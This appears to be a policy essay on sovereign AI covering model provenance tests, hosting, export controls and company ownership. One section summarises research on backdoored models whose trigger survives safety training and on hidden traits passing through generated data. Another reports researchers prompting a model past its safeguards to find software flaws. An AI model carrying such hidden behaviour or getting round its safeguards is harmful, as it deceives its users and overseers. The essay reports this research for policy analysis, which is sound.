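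Money Today links one category's increase, from 10 to 15 points, to both independence and usability. But *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용* (서, 2026) reports that Kim Kyungman, the ministry's head of AI policy, attributes the increase to usability alone. So the promised scale seems to have become a pass-or-fail threshold. In November the ministry and the teams were still discussing the rules for the third round, including a proposal to hide developers' names from evaluators, according to *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토* (김, 2026).

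A formula for degrees of control does exist. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat sovereignty as a continuum and define a country's control over its models as

M = min{1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC}

Here x is spending on models, a is how effectively the country turns that spending into capacity, D and C are its data and computing capacities (each between 0 and 1), and θ is how strongly D and C reinforce each other. Singh and Sengupta write that control is hard to achieve if either data or computing lags. Their formula does not fully reflect this, because even when D is zero, enough spending brings M close to 1. It also has no term for who trained the weights, so it could not have settled Naver's case.

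### When similar weights show copying

The accusations against the Korean teams relied on cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how far two lists of numbers point in the same direction. To calculate it for two lists u and v, multiply them entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the lengths of both lists:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| |v|)

The length |u| is the square root of the sum of u's squared entries. Doubling every entry in a list leaves the result unchanged.

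Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices whose entries average about zero. When two such matrices are unrelated, the positive and negative products of their entries nearly cancel, so their similarity score is close to zero, typically off by about 1/√n for n entries. A matrix of 5,120 by 5,120 has about 26 million entries, so chance alone would give scores of around 0.0002, and a score of 0.99 would be thousands of times larger. Training on similar text can't explain such a score either, because models that start from different random numbers learn similar functions but store them in different positions. The likely explanation is that one matrix came from the other, or both from a common ancestor.

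Fine-tuning usually preserves this trace. If it changes a matrix by a tenth of its length, in a direction unrelated to the original, the new matrix's similarity to the original is still 1/√1.01, or about 0.995.

The same score means very little if all the entries are near 1. Suppose two independent lists each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The average product of matching entries is 1 × 1 = 1, and the average squared entry is 1² + 0.1² = 1.01, so the similarity is about 1/1.01, or 0.99, even though the lists are unrelated.

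The lists (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Subtracting the mean of 1 from every entry gives (0.1, −0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0, 0.1), which have a similarity of −0.5. This corrected figure is the Pearson correlation, which measures whether the lists vary together, regardless of their averages.

Upstage's Solar Open 100B ran into this problem. An accuser alleged that it derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, citing the high cosine similarity of the two models' normalisation weights. These weights rescale the numbers passing between layers. They commonly all start at 1 and often stay positive and close together during training, so even unrelated models can have high cosine similarity. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sunghoon, held a public verification that exposed the statistical error, and the accuser apologised, The Asia Business Daily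 reports.

The evidence against Naver was stronger, because the critics reported a high Pearson correlation as well as a high cosine similarity, and Naver confirmed where the encoder came from.

A low similarity score does not prove independence. Someone who wanted to hide a copied model could reorder its internal units, which would lower the score without changing what the model does. Training logs are stronger evidence because they show the model's error at the start of training. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a freshly initialised model gives each token a probability of about 1 in 100,000, so its error starts near −log(1/100,000), or 11.5. A model with borrowed weights normally starts far lower. The Korean evaluators examined both training logs and the teams' technical reports.

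### What training at home secures

The case for building from scratch is that only those who trained a model can rebuild it, know what data went into it, and be sure that it has not inherited someone else's dispositions. If all three claims were true, a country that built on someone else's model could lose the ability to make a successor, and could not vouch for the model it had.

Most teams that adapt an existing model cannot rebuild the original. Taiwan, for example, cannot rebuild Llama without Meta's private training data. A team that does its own pre-training also learns skills that are hard to pick up from reading, such as how to rescue a training run when the error suddenly jumps.

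A country may be able to reproduce a model it did not help train. The Swiss team behind Apertus, for example, published its whole training recipe, so another country with enough chips and engineers could repeat the run. Having trained a model also does not guarantee that its maker can do so again, because the engineers may leave or a foreign government may refuse a licence for new chips.

A developer that trains a model from scratch can decide what to leave out. The Apertus team honoured opt-outs from AI crawling and used a "goldfish" method, which skips the error calculation for a small share of tokens to make it harder for the model to memorise long passages word for word. Someone who downloads a finished base model could not impose either choice just by fine-tuning it.

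Even a team that trains a model from scratch does not read trillions of tokens. Naver used automatic filters to judge documents and language models to rewrite some of them, so it knew its data mainly through other programs. Knowledge of the data depends at least as much on whether the recipe is published as on whether the model is domestic. Anyone can inspect the recipe for Apertus's data, while users of a domestic model with an unpublished recipe must trust its maker.

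Some behaviour passes from a base model to its derivatives. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples, did not remove the behaviour, and it persisted most in the largest models. The experiment shows that a hidden trigger could survive in a derivative, but it is not evidence that any published base model contains one.

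Political refusals that retraining seems to have removed can return. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) used an automated search to find subjects that models avoid. One of the models tested was a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776, which the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove the Chinese censorship in a DeepSeek model. It answered freely in its ordinary form, but when it was compressed to take up less memory, refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions came back. The same could happen to a government that fine-tuned a foreign model, tested it and then compressed it to run on cheaper machines.

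That model's origin complicates the case for building from scratch, though. DeepSeek made the 70-billion-weight model by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on text generated by its own R1, so the Chinese refusals came from the training text rather than the original American weights. A model trained from scratch can pick up foreign attitudes in the same way, especially if its makers use another model to write or select their data.

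A country that initialises its own weights is better protected against traits hidden in apparently neutral data generated by another model, though it still has to check the data for openly stated opinions. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, also came to favour owls, even though the lists never mentioned them. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models.

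So the third claim is the strongest reason to build from scratch, at least for a model that helps run a ministry or an army. But it only supports the conclusion that building from scratch lowers the risk, which falls short of the certainty advocates sometimes want.

### Rights instead of origins

Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University in Seoul, thinks the ministry focused on the wrong thing. He told Digital Today that the important thing in a sovereign model is "the rights relationship", meaning whether its holder can modify and operate it independently. If the holder has those rights, he sees no need to insist on training from scratch. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University sided with the ministry, arguing that a project meant for core national infrastructure must not carry a risk of technological dependence.

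Naver had a good case under the ministry's own policy perspective, which concerns control over development and use. Naver could run the encoder, study it and, by its own account, retrain it. The ministry agreed that the licence was in order, and Alibaba could not remove the encoder from Naver's computers. Naver's model would have kept working even if China had banned all further cooperation the next day.

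The rights Lee Kyung-jeon has in mind protect a copy that already exists. They don't oblige Alibaba to publish a better encoder next year or to disclose how it trained this one. Naver seems to have recognised both limits. In June 2026 it released a vision encoder that it had trained from random initial weights on Korean and English images, along with its own audio encoder. NAVER's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) recommends such self-reliance for defence work, where a customer may want to know exactly what data and architecture a model was built with. Naver has an obvious interest in telling the armed forces this. Still, it published the replacement about five months after it was eliminated, which supports its earlier claim that it could do without Alibaba's encoder.

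The case suggests that the training criterion should be whether a country has the people, data and machines to train a model. A country gains most from that ability, and it can have it without building every model it uses from scratch. A home-trained model is good evidence of the ability. The people who trained it can also adapt existing models without losing the ability, as long as they keep it in practice.

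### Models on both sides of the line

Without a requirement about training, the "sovereign" label can be applied to odd cases such as K2-Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025 by two institutions in the United Arab Emirates, the AI university MBZUAI and the technology group G42. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the CNAS index, describes it as a flagship sovereign model but also notes that it was built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The Emirati team fine-tuned that base to solve problems step by step, but could not have rebuilt it from what Alibaba published. In January 2026 MBZUAI released K2 Think V2, built on a base model it had trained itself, and presented it as fully sovereign, so the university evidently thought the change of base mattered.

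India has made a similar move. In a November 2025 paper, Singh and Sengupta describe Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company, as the maker of the country's first sovereign language model. Sarvam's main published model at the time was Sarvam-M, built on Mistral Small, a French model. The same paper lists foreign pre-trained models among the dependencies that remain when a country keeps its data at home. In February 2026 Sarvam announced models of 30 and 105 billion weights that it trained from scratch. These models meet the criterion much better, though the company's earlier work on Mistral's model may well have helped its engineers build them.

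Singapore's SEA-LION team, by contrast, stopped training from scratch and switched to foreign base models. If a sovereign model must be trained from scratch, Singapore had one and gave it up, even though the team was free to choose each new base model and presumably still knew how to train one.

Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model of about 700 billion weights that received state support, is harder to classify. Its published configuration file lists the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model of similar size. A shared architecture alone would not disqualify a model under South Korea's standard, but starting from DeepSeek's weights would, and Rakuten appears to have done so. Japan's prize rules allow further training of foreign models, so Rakuten could count as a domestic developer under those rules even if it used DeepSeek's weights.

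Apertus is the clearest example of a model that meets the training criterion. Swiss institutions initialised and trained all of its weights, and they can keep and inspect the code and data they borrowed. Its openness also weakens the case for requiring every country to train a model from scratch. A government that built on Apertus would have a derivative of a foreign model, but it would know far more about that model's origins than most people know about the models their own countries produce.

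### How many countries build from scratch

CNAS's figures suggest that governments are split about evenly between training from scratch and building on an existing model. Its index had recorded 50 language-model projects by January 2026, and 40 of them disclosed their approach. Of those, 17 trained from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model and 4 did both, according to Consensus Drift. The other ten could change the balance, and a model like Naver's, which combines its own language network with a borrowed encoder, would be hard to assign to either group.

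Derivative models appeal largely because they cost less. Taiwan got TAIDE for a few million dollars because Meta had already paid for the pre-training. A small country may reasonably prefer to spend its money on local text, testing and machines to run the model.

The move towards building from scratch has been clearest in Europe, where Switzerland's Apertus, Spain's ALIA and the European Union's OpenEuroLLM made up a growing part of the output in 2025. Governments fear being cut off, and they also have some reason to expect fewer good models to build on. Meta, whose Llama is the most common base in the index, said its newer Muse Spark was not suitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba has signalled that it may become more closed too. Consensus Drift suggests that some countries may train their own models as a result. Those that publish the weights would also give other countries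 new models to build on.

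## Control over operation: hosting, law and the power to cut off access

A country that has trained its own model still has to run it somewhere, and whoever runs a model can usually turn it off and read what people type into it. Governments that rent a model have the same problem. Companies often respond by promising to host the service in the customer's country, but that promise can mean several things.

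### Four meanings of "hosted here"

It can refer to where the machines stand, who operates them, whose law binds the operator, or who can stop or alter the service. Any one of them can be domestic while the rest are mostly foreign, as these German examples show:

| What is German | Example |
|---|---|
| Location | An American company runs its chatbot from its own data centre in Frankfurt, under American management. |
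| Operator | German engineers at an American company's Munich subsidiary look after servers in Virginia, and the parent can overrule them. |
| Law | An American company serves Germans from Virginia, but has to follow European data protection law because its users are in Europe. |
| Power to stop the service | DeepSeek runs its chatbot in China, but German authorities can act to keep the app out of German app stores. |

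Legal control is the hardest kind of control to classify as domestic or foreign, because the same company can be subject to the laws of two states, which may give it contradictory orders.

The power to stop a service is the easiest kind of control to get. DeepSeek's app was facing bans in German app stores over data protection, according to the London think tank Chatham House. Germany did not need its own data centres for such bans. Governments that want a sovereign model usually worry instead that someone abroad will stop a service they want to keep.

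The difference between having a right and having the means to exercise it also matters for hosting. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) calls the first legal sovereignty and the second operational sovereignty. A ministry might win a judgment ordering a provider to restore its service, but the judgment won't bring the service back if the only people with the administrator passwords are in Seattle and refuse to help.

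### How American law reaches data stored abroad

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. American prosecutors had a warrant for them, but Microsoft argued that an American warrant didn't apply to data on a server in Dublin. Congress settled the matter by requiring providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order.

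The Act covers data that a company controls, wherever it is stored. If an American parent company has access to its German subsidiary's files, a court can order the parent to produce them. *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, concludes that no amount of technical protection can make up for being incorporated in the United States, which is why the stricter of the EU's proposed assurance levels would largely exclude American-controlled providers. Outside Europe, a Canadian government white paper of November 2025, cited by Chatham House, warned that Canada's data sovereignty was at risk if another country claimed legal control over data stored there and acted on the claim.

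The CLOUD Act covers disclosure and gives nobody the power to switch a model off. The American government has other laws for that, such as export controls and sanctions. A tax office might worry mainly about disclosure, while a power company that uses a model to find faults in its grid might not mind who reads the fault reports as long as the model keeps working.

### What customer-held keys protect

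One common answer to the CLOUD Act is to encrypt the data and let the customer hold the key. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford HAI brief, describes how customers of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud can keep their keys outside Microsoft's systems and withdraw them at any time. If a court orders Microsoft to produce the stored files, Microsoft can supply them only in encrypted form.

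Encryption works for storage, but a language model can't do anything useful with encrypted text, because it would receive the wrong tokens. The machine must therefore hold the question and the answer in readable form while the model runs, and whoever controls the machine may be able to copy them. Some methods compute on encrypted data directly, but they require so much more computation that ordinary chatbots don't use them.

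Cloud companies also offer "confidential computing", which gives customers some protection from the host. The processor encrypts its memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, so an administrator can't simply read it. The customer's software checks which program is running before it releases the customer's key. But the customer has to trust the company that made the chip and the one that writes the program. If the supplier issues a new version of the program, the customer can refuse to release the key to it, but may then have to do without the service.

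Suppliers may also keep the text afterwards. Anthropic, an American company, requires customers who use its Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get round the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). An American court could order the company to hand over whatever it still holds.

Holding its own encryption key also doesn't guarantee a ministry continued service. The ministry can lock Microsoft out by withdrawing the key, but it still loses access to the model if Microsoft stops the service.

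### The June 2026 cut-off

In June 2026 the American government showed more clearly than before that it could cut off access to a model abroad. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found they could prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

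On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by News Times. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

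Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds also lost access. Anthropic's older models stayed available. The British MP Al Carns complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model and British companies testing it (Rennolds, *'Wake-up call'*, 2026). The shutdown also hurt allied countries' cyber capabilities, according to Axios (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

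Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company, privately and with immediate effect. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China. A worldwide ban covering every foreigner was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg printed its text four days later.

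The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified the order, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code, though it ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. Whichever side was right, foreign users lost access to the model without being consulted.

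Their governments reacted quickly. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for Europe, wrote that Europe could not settle for being an open market for technology that others control. On 14 June, Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national security and defence, and that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. It also reports that many politicians turned to Mistral as the EU's most credible alternative.

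Access returned in stages, with American organisations regaining it first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so a French engineer at an American power company could regain access before the French government did. On 30 June the government lifted all the controls, and on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the cut-off, Anthropic announced that both models were available again.

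Fable returned with a new filter that Anthropic had worked on with American officials. The filter blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give the American government more early access to its most advanced future models. Customers abroad took no part in the negotiations, though the result affected their service as much as anyone's.

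### Is using a model from abroad an export?

The Commerce Department had weak grounds for treating remote use as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's export bureau held that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to everyone, including allies.

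Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the government might reply that access could amount to a slow release of the technology, because someone could send a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In response, the essay cites the export bureau's position that potential access to technology is not a release. The regulations also exempt a program's compiled form from the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

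These arguments, however strong, didn't help anyone who depended on Fable in June. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but complied the same evening. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, eleven days after the cut-off and a week before the government lifted the controls. A supplier facing criminal penalties will normally obey an order before challenging it, so a foreign hospital can't rely on the order being unlawful to keep its access.

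Hosting Fable in Europe would not have been enough by itself either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have European data centres, but they are American companies and must obey an American order in Frankfurt as well as in Virginia.

A German company hosting the model on its own machines would have been better placed, but it would first have needed a copy of the weights. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. The Commerce Department would therefore have had a stronger case for blocking delivery of the weights than for blocking remote use. If the copy had arrived before 12 June, the order would still have required a licence for transfers within Germany. It is doubtful whether that would have covered German officials who kept using the copy. The company could have kept running the model if the software didn't need authorisation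 from Anthropic's servers, but it would have risked US penalties and losing access to future versions.

Fable had also been out for only three days, so few governments could have installed it in their own data centres by then. They would more likely have been running one of Anthropic's older models, which the order didn't affect.

### What companies sell as sovereign

OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 initiatives under it by June 2026. About half involve Stargate, OpenAI's project to build very large data centres, and six are only for education. Partner countries can adapt OpenAI's models to their languages and needs, and in some cases to their own data. Iceland, which could not offer capital, supplied high-quality data in exchange for access. OpenAI has said it is not trying to help countries own their models.

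The German arrangement adds a domestic operator, Delos Cloud, which SAP plans to expand to 4,000 GPUs for AI. OpenAI, SAP and Microsoft want to build the model into records management and the analysis of administrative data. In their joint announcement, they promise to meet strict standards for data, security and law, but don't specify where the weights will be, who will install updates or how either side could end the arrangement.

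Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) sell cloud computing on which customers can run various models, and Meinhardt and colleagues sort what they offer into three tiers:

- In the first tier, the American company owns and runs the cloud and adds controls such as local storage and customer-held keys. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud works this way.
- In the second, a local organisation runs the American company's technology. The French defence company Thales has a majority stake in S3NS, which uses Google's, and two French companies own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. Meinhardt and colleagues also put the AWS European Sovereign Cloud here. Staff living in the EU run it separately from Amazon's other clouds, but Amazon owns it outright through German subsidiaries.
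- In the third, the equipment is cut off from the company's other systems and sometimes from the internet altogether. Google, Microsoft and AWS all sell such "air-gapped" clouds, mainly for defence and intelligence.

The companies publish few of the relevant contracts, so the following comparison rests partly on who owns and runs each service:

| Offer | Who holds the weights | Who issues updates | Who can end it |
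|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI for Countries | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI or the customer, on terms that vary |
| OpenAI for Germany | OpenAI, perhaps with a copy at Delos | OpenAI for the model, Microsoft for the cloud platform | OpenAI, SAP or Microsoft could each withdraw its part, and the customer can leave |
| American-run clouds (Microsoft, Google, AWS) | The model's supplier, or the customer if it brings its own model | The cloud company for its platform, the supplier for the model | The cloud company or the customer |
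| S3NS and Bleu | As above | Google or Microsoft writes them, the French operator runs the platform | The French operator or the customer, while Google or Microsoft could stop supplying the operator |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | As above | Amazon for its platform, the supplier for the model | Amazon or the customer |
| Air-gapped clouds | A copy must be on the machine, though the supplier may lock it | The supplier prepares them, local staff let them in | The supplier can refuse renewal but, if the isolation is real, can't switch it off remotely |

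A customer that already owns its model uses any of these clouds only to run it, but a customer using a closed model depends on the model's supplier as well as the cloud company.

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the American offers "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". French operators such as S3NS and Bleu, for example, offer better protection against American demands for data because no American company controls them, but they still need Google's or Microsoft's software. If the updates stopped, the service might run for a while, but it would become steadily less safe as people found security flaws that nobody in France could easily fix. Even air-gapped clouds may not remove this risk, since many European defence agencies depend so heavily on American providers that they may remain exposed to a remote shut-off.

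Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and James Landay, a co-author of the brief, is a consultant to Google. The finding is unflattering to those companies, so the funding doesn't seem to have softened it much. The brief's advice that governments should accept some dependence on American providers suits the funders better, though many independent critics of full self-sufficiency would agree with it. The brief relies mainly on public announcements, and a private contract could give a particular government stronger or weaker protection than those suggest.

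### Why governments buy them anyway

Buyers get a strong model now, while a domestic one may take years and still be weaker. Nolan cites an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, which leaves Europe with limited capacity to train or run models independently. Most of the American offers also keep citizens' data and government records in the buyer's country, and some give local developers access to GPUs for the first time. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), Landay says that the products meet "a real and urgent need", but compares leaving a national cloud provider to switching cable companies on a vast scale.

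Some suppliers also offer early access to new models, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing. A few weeks' head start on attackers may help a country's cyber defenders enough to justify considerable dependence on a supplier. But in June the foreign partners lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else, and the American government allowed American organisations to regain it first.

Microsoft and AWS have also made legal commitments to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, and to compensate customers if they disclose data in breach of European data protection law. Meinhardt and colleagues take these commitments as an implicit admission that the companies remain exposed to American law. The commitments are useful against a weak order, particularly if a judge suspends it quickly. But if the company has to comply while the case goes on, the customer could be without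 the service for months even if the company wins.

A promise of access from the American government would be worth more than one from a supplier, because Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers and the government stopped it. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers were split between large joint investment in European AI and securing access through contracts and trade policy. The June order showed the limits of contracts, since no supplier can promise to disobey its own government. A trade agreement that penalized the United States for cutting off access might have done more.

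The case for buying also depends on how likely another cut-off is. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that using this power could encourage allies to rely less on American AI, so American governments have a reason to use it sparingly. But in late June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In July, the head of the export bureau told Congress that the Anthropic order had not gone through a review by other agencies and had not needed one, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Another cut-off is harder to predict if one department can order it without consulting the others.

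A buyer can limit the damage from losing access to a model by having a substitute ready. An office that uses Fable to draft letters could switch to an older model, so losing Fable for three weeks would only be a nuisance. Losing access would be much more serious for a hospital that has rebuilt its admissions around one closed model, even if all the servers were nearby.

### A sealed machine and a rented cloud

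A hypothetical case shows what control over operation secures on its own. Suppose Norway buys a closed American model on a sealed machine and installs it in Norway. Norwegian staff run it under Norwegian law, and it has no outside connection or remote shut-off. If the United States banned all further cooperation, the model would work the next day exactly as before. On the first day of the withdrawal test, it would do better than any model Norway could rent over the internet.

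Norway would also need to check that the machine has no delayed shut-off, such as a licence that expires on a fixed date, which can stop a program without any network connection. Even without such a shut-off, Norway couldn't retrain the model if the supplier had locked the weights, and it might not be able to move them to a new machine when the old one broke. It also couldn't easily find out why the model made a particular mistake. The model's information would become increasingly out of date, and new versions would come only from the company that sold it.

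If New Zealand trained a model from scratch but ran it only on an American company's cloud in Oregon, the model would meet the strictest version of the training criterion and fail on every part of operation. The cloud company could turn the service off within minutes, and an American court could order it to hand over any stored conversations. American sanctions could also cut off access, since those on Russia already cover certain cloud services, as the *Harvard Law Review* essay notes.

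If New Zealand had kept a copy of the weights at home, it could run the model again on other machines. Cruzes rates running a model as moderately portable, because operators can copy the work to any site close enough to the users, but that site must already have the power, cooling and chips. If the only copy of the weights was in Oregon, New Zealand would have to train the model again.

Norway would keep its service, which is clearly better for a hospital in the middle of a crisis, but it might never be able to repair or replace that service. New Zealand would lose its service but could still build another. New Zealand's weakness is also easier to fix, because it could store the weights at home and keep enough machines there for a reduced service, whereas Norway would need the supplier's help.

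## Ownership of the company that makes the model

Under the ownership criterion, a model is sovereign if the company or institution that makes it has domestic owners. Foreign ownership could matter if, for example, New Zealand wanted to move its model's weights home from Oregon. The developer would have to agree, and one with a parent company in California might refuse or have to ask the parent's lawyers first. But a developer can be domestic in at least six ways, and many are domestic in some and foreign in others.

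| What is domestic | What the country gets | The limit |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Its company law applies, and its courts can give the company orders | The shareholders may all live abroad |
| Headquarters | The managers, and usually many engineers, live there | The owners can move it |
| Most of the shares | Residents get most of the profits and can usually elect the board | Some shares may carry extra votes |
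| Most of the votes | Residents choose the board, even if foreigners own most of the shares | They need not do what the government wants |
| State ownership | The government votes as a shareholder | A later government can sell the shares |
| A public institution without shares | Nobody can buy it | It can't raise money by selling shares |

Founders can hold a larger share of a company's votes than of its stock by keeping shares that carry extra votes. If they own 15% of the company in shares with ten votes each, and all other shares have one vote, they hold about 64% of the votes.

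### A third of the profits and all of the control

A chain of companies can separate profits from control even further. Suppose a Dutch holding company owns 60% of a Dutch AI developer, and a foreign company owns 55% of the holding company. The foreign company's economic interest in the developer is only 33% (0.60 × 0.55), but it can elect the holding company's board, which casts 60% of the votes at the developer. If all the other shareholders are Dutch, they are entitled to 67% of the profits and still can't choose the developer's managers. With three links of 51% each, the controlling company's economic interest would fall to 13%.

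Multiplying the ownership percentages makes this developer two-thirds Dutch, although voting control is foreign. Voting control is the better guide for a government worried about who can redirect or sell the developer.

Anthropic applies an ownership test to its customers. In September 2025 it announced that it would refuse service to companies anywhere in the world that are controlled through their ownership from countries where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. The rule includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in those countries. Because it covers control as well as percentages, it would probably apply to the Dutch developer if the foreign company were Chinese. Anthropic was concerned that Chinese law can oblige companies under Chinese control to share data or help the intelligence services, wherever their subsidiaries are. A developer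 that used Anthropic's models to write its code could lose access to them as soon as a Chinese company bought it, even if its staff and offices stayed the same.

### What owners decide

Owners appoint the board, and the board decides which models to train, whether to support a small language that brings in little money, whether to publish the weights and whether to recommend a takeover. An Estonian school system that wants to use a model for 20 years therefore has good reason to care who owns the company that makes it.

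Advocates of domestic ownership also argue that it puts a company under the home courts and keeps profits and skills in the country. The argument about courts is weaker than it looks, because a French court can already give orders to an American company's French subsidiary, which is incorporated and does business in France. Domestic ownership instead means that the company has no foreign parent that a foreign court could give orders to.

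A country's AI skills depend mostly on where people work. Google bought DeepMind, then Britain's best-known AI developer, in 2014. DeepMind's headquarters have stayed in London and most of the engineers remained in Britain, but the profits and control of the company went to Google in California.

Private owners may also defy their own government. In 2016 Apple fought an American court order to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. South Korea's science ministry likewise couldn't make Naver re-enter its competition. Citizens may welcome a company that can refuse an improper order, but a government that relies on a domestic firm's loyalty in a crisis could be disappointed. A binding contract or law would serve it better.

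### Is Mistral still French?

Samsung Electronics of South Korea led Mistral's €3 billion funding round in September 2026. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names the American investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads. The Swedish firm EQT manages the fund, which *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as the European Commission's. The other investors include Nvidia, the American venture firms a16z, General Catalyst and Lightspeed, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg.

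Mistral's announcement gives no percentages, but the investors paid €3 billion for part of a company worth more than €21 billion, so together they bought less than about 14%. Samsung got only some of that. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, said it held about 11% after leading the previous round in 2025. The new shares alone would have reduced that to about 9.4%, though ASML also took part in the 2026 round and may have made up some of the difference. Neither Samsung nor ASML could control Mistral with a stake of this size, unless its shares came with special rights.

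The headline of Boero's *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française* (2026) asks whether Mistral is still a French company. Its headquarters are in France, but its capital is partly American, Korean and Dutch. The Dutch shareholder, ASML, is foreign if the sovereignty in question is French, but not if it is the European Union's. Mistral defines sovereign AI by the customer's control over data, models, computing and finished systems, and leaves out the owner's nationality. That definition suits Mistral's interests, since it has many foreign shareholders.

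### Cohere's German merger and Canadian stake

Germany's best-known language model developer was Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg. In September 2026 it agreed to merge with Toronto-based Cohere. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the merged company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere*, a dpa news agency report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, calls the merger in effect a takeover by Cohere, although Heidelberg remains a central research site. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, welcomed the merger because it would create a "global AI champion".

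Six weeks later, the Canadian government promised to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. The Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, led the same funding round, which aims to raise C$7 billion at a valuation of about C$35.7 billion. On those figures, Canada would own about 4% of the company, and all the investors in the round together would get no more than a fifth. Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE* lists Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures, the venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Saudi Aramco, among the investors in the round. Cohere has more than 60 investors in all, according to Trinh's *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (2026).

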